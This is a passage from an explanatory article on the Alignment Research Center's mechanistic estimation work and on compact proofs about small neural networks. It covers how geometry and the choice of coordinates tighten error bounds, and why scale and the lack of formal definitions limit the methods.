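The Alignment Research Center has developed mechanistic estimates for other random problems too. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that compete with sampling on tasks such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. None of these problems involves learned parameters. The center has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

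Trained networks are much harder to analyse, because training gives the weights structure that the formulas for random weights don't account for. *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained networks with two layers. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, says that the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires finding and using such structure. It adds that someone could in principle scramble a network's weights so thoroughly that no efficient analysis would reveal more than the network's outputs do. The group therefore plans to follow the structure as it forms during training.

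In *returning to arc*, Paul Christiano, the organisation's executive director, says good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but he thinks it less than 50% likely that finding them is about as easy as training the networks. He puts the chance of the group achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

### What geometry contributes

Most of these methods use some geometry, though rarely the kinds researchers usually study in language models. The compact proofs use the directions and sizes of weight matrices. The crosscoder proof uses feature directions, and cumulants describe the position and shape of the cloud of activations. None of the proofs or estimates relies on a loop, a curved manifold or a steering vector.

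The weekday circle shows how such a shape could help. The rule $m > 2e$ assumes that one error can lower Friday's logit by the full $e$ and raise Thursday's by the full $e$. But no single change to the hidden state can do both, because the two days' unembeddings point in similar directions. The answer stays Friday as long as the hidden state is closer to Friday's point than to any other day's. The error can therefore be up to 1.74, half the distance between neighbouring days, instead of 0.75. If every layer adds 0.1 without amplifying earlier errors, the guarantee holds for 17 layers instead of 7.

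Other geometric facts could help in the same way. If features barely interact, we can check them separately in a proof. If the hidden states stay in a region where later layers hardly stretch the differences between them, $K$ is smaller. But these facts have to hold for every input the proof covers. Measuring 10,000 states may suggest where to look for a limit, but another input could still produce a state far outside the measured range.

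The bound also depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a head's query and key matrices both leave vectors unchanged. Each can then lengthen a vector by a factor of at most 1, so the product of these limits is 1. The rescaling from the earlier two-key example doesn't change the attention scores, but it lets each matrix lengthen a vector tenfold, so the product rises to 100. Since the model's outputs don't change, a proof can use whichever coordinates give the tightest bound.

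These results are all for networks much smaller than deployed language models. The transformers that pick the largest number have about 8,300 parameters, roughly a millionth as many as Llama 3.1 8B, and the largest deployed models are bigger than that. The story-writing model has about 1/240 as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, and its informative bounds cover only one layer at a time. The largest random networks that Wu and colleagues tested have about 850,000 weights and are untrained.

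Besides size, another obstacle is the need for formal definitions. Gross and colleagues can bound any aspect of performance that can be formally defined, such as whether a model returns the largest number. Honesty and sycophancy have no comparable definition, and neither does the range of prompts that users might write.
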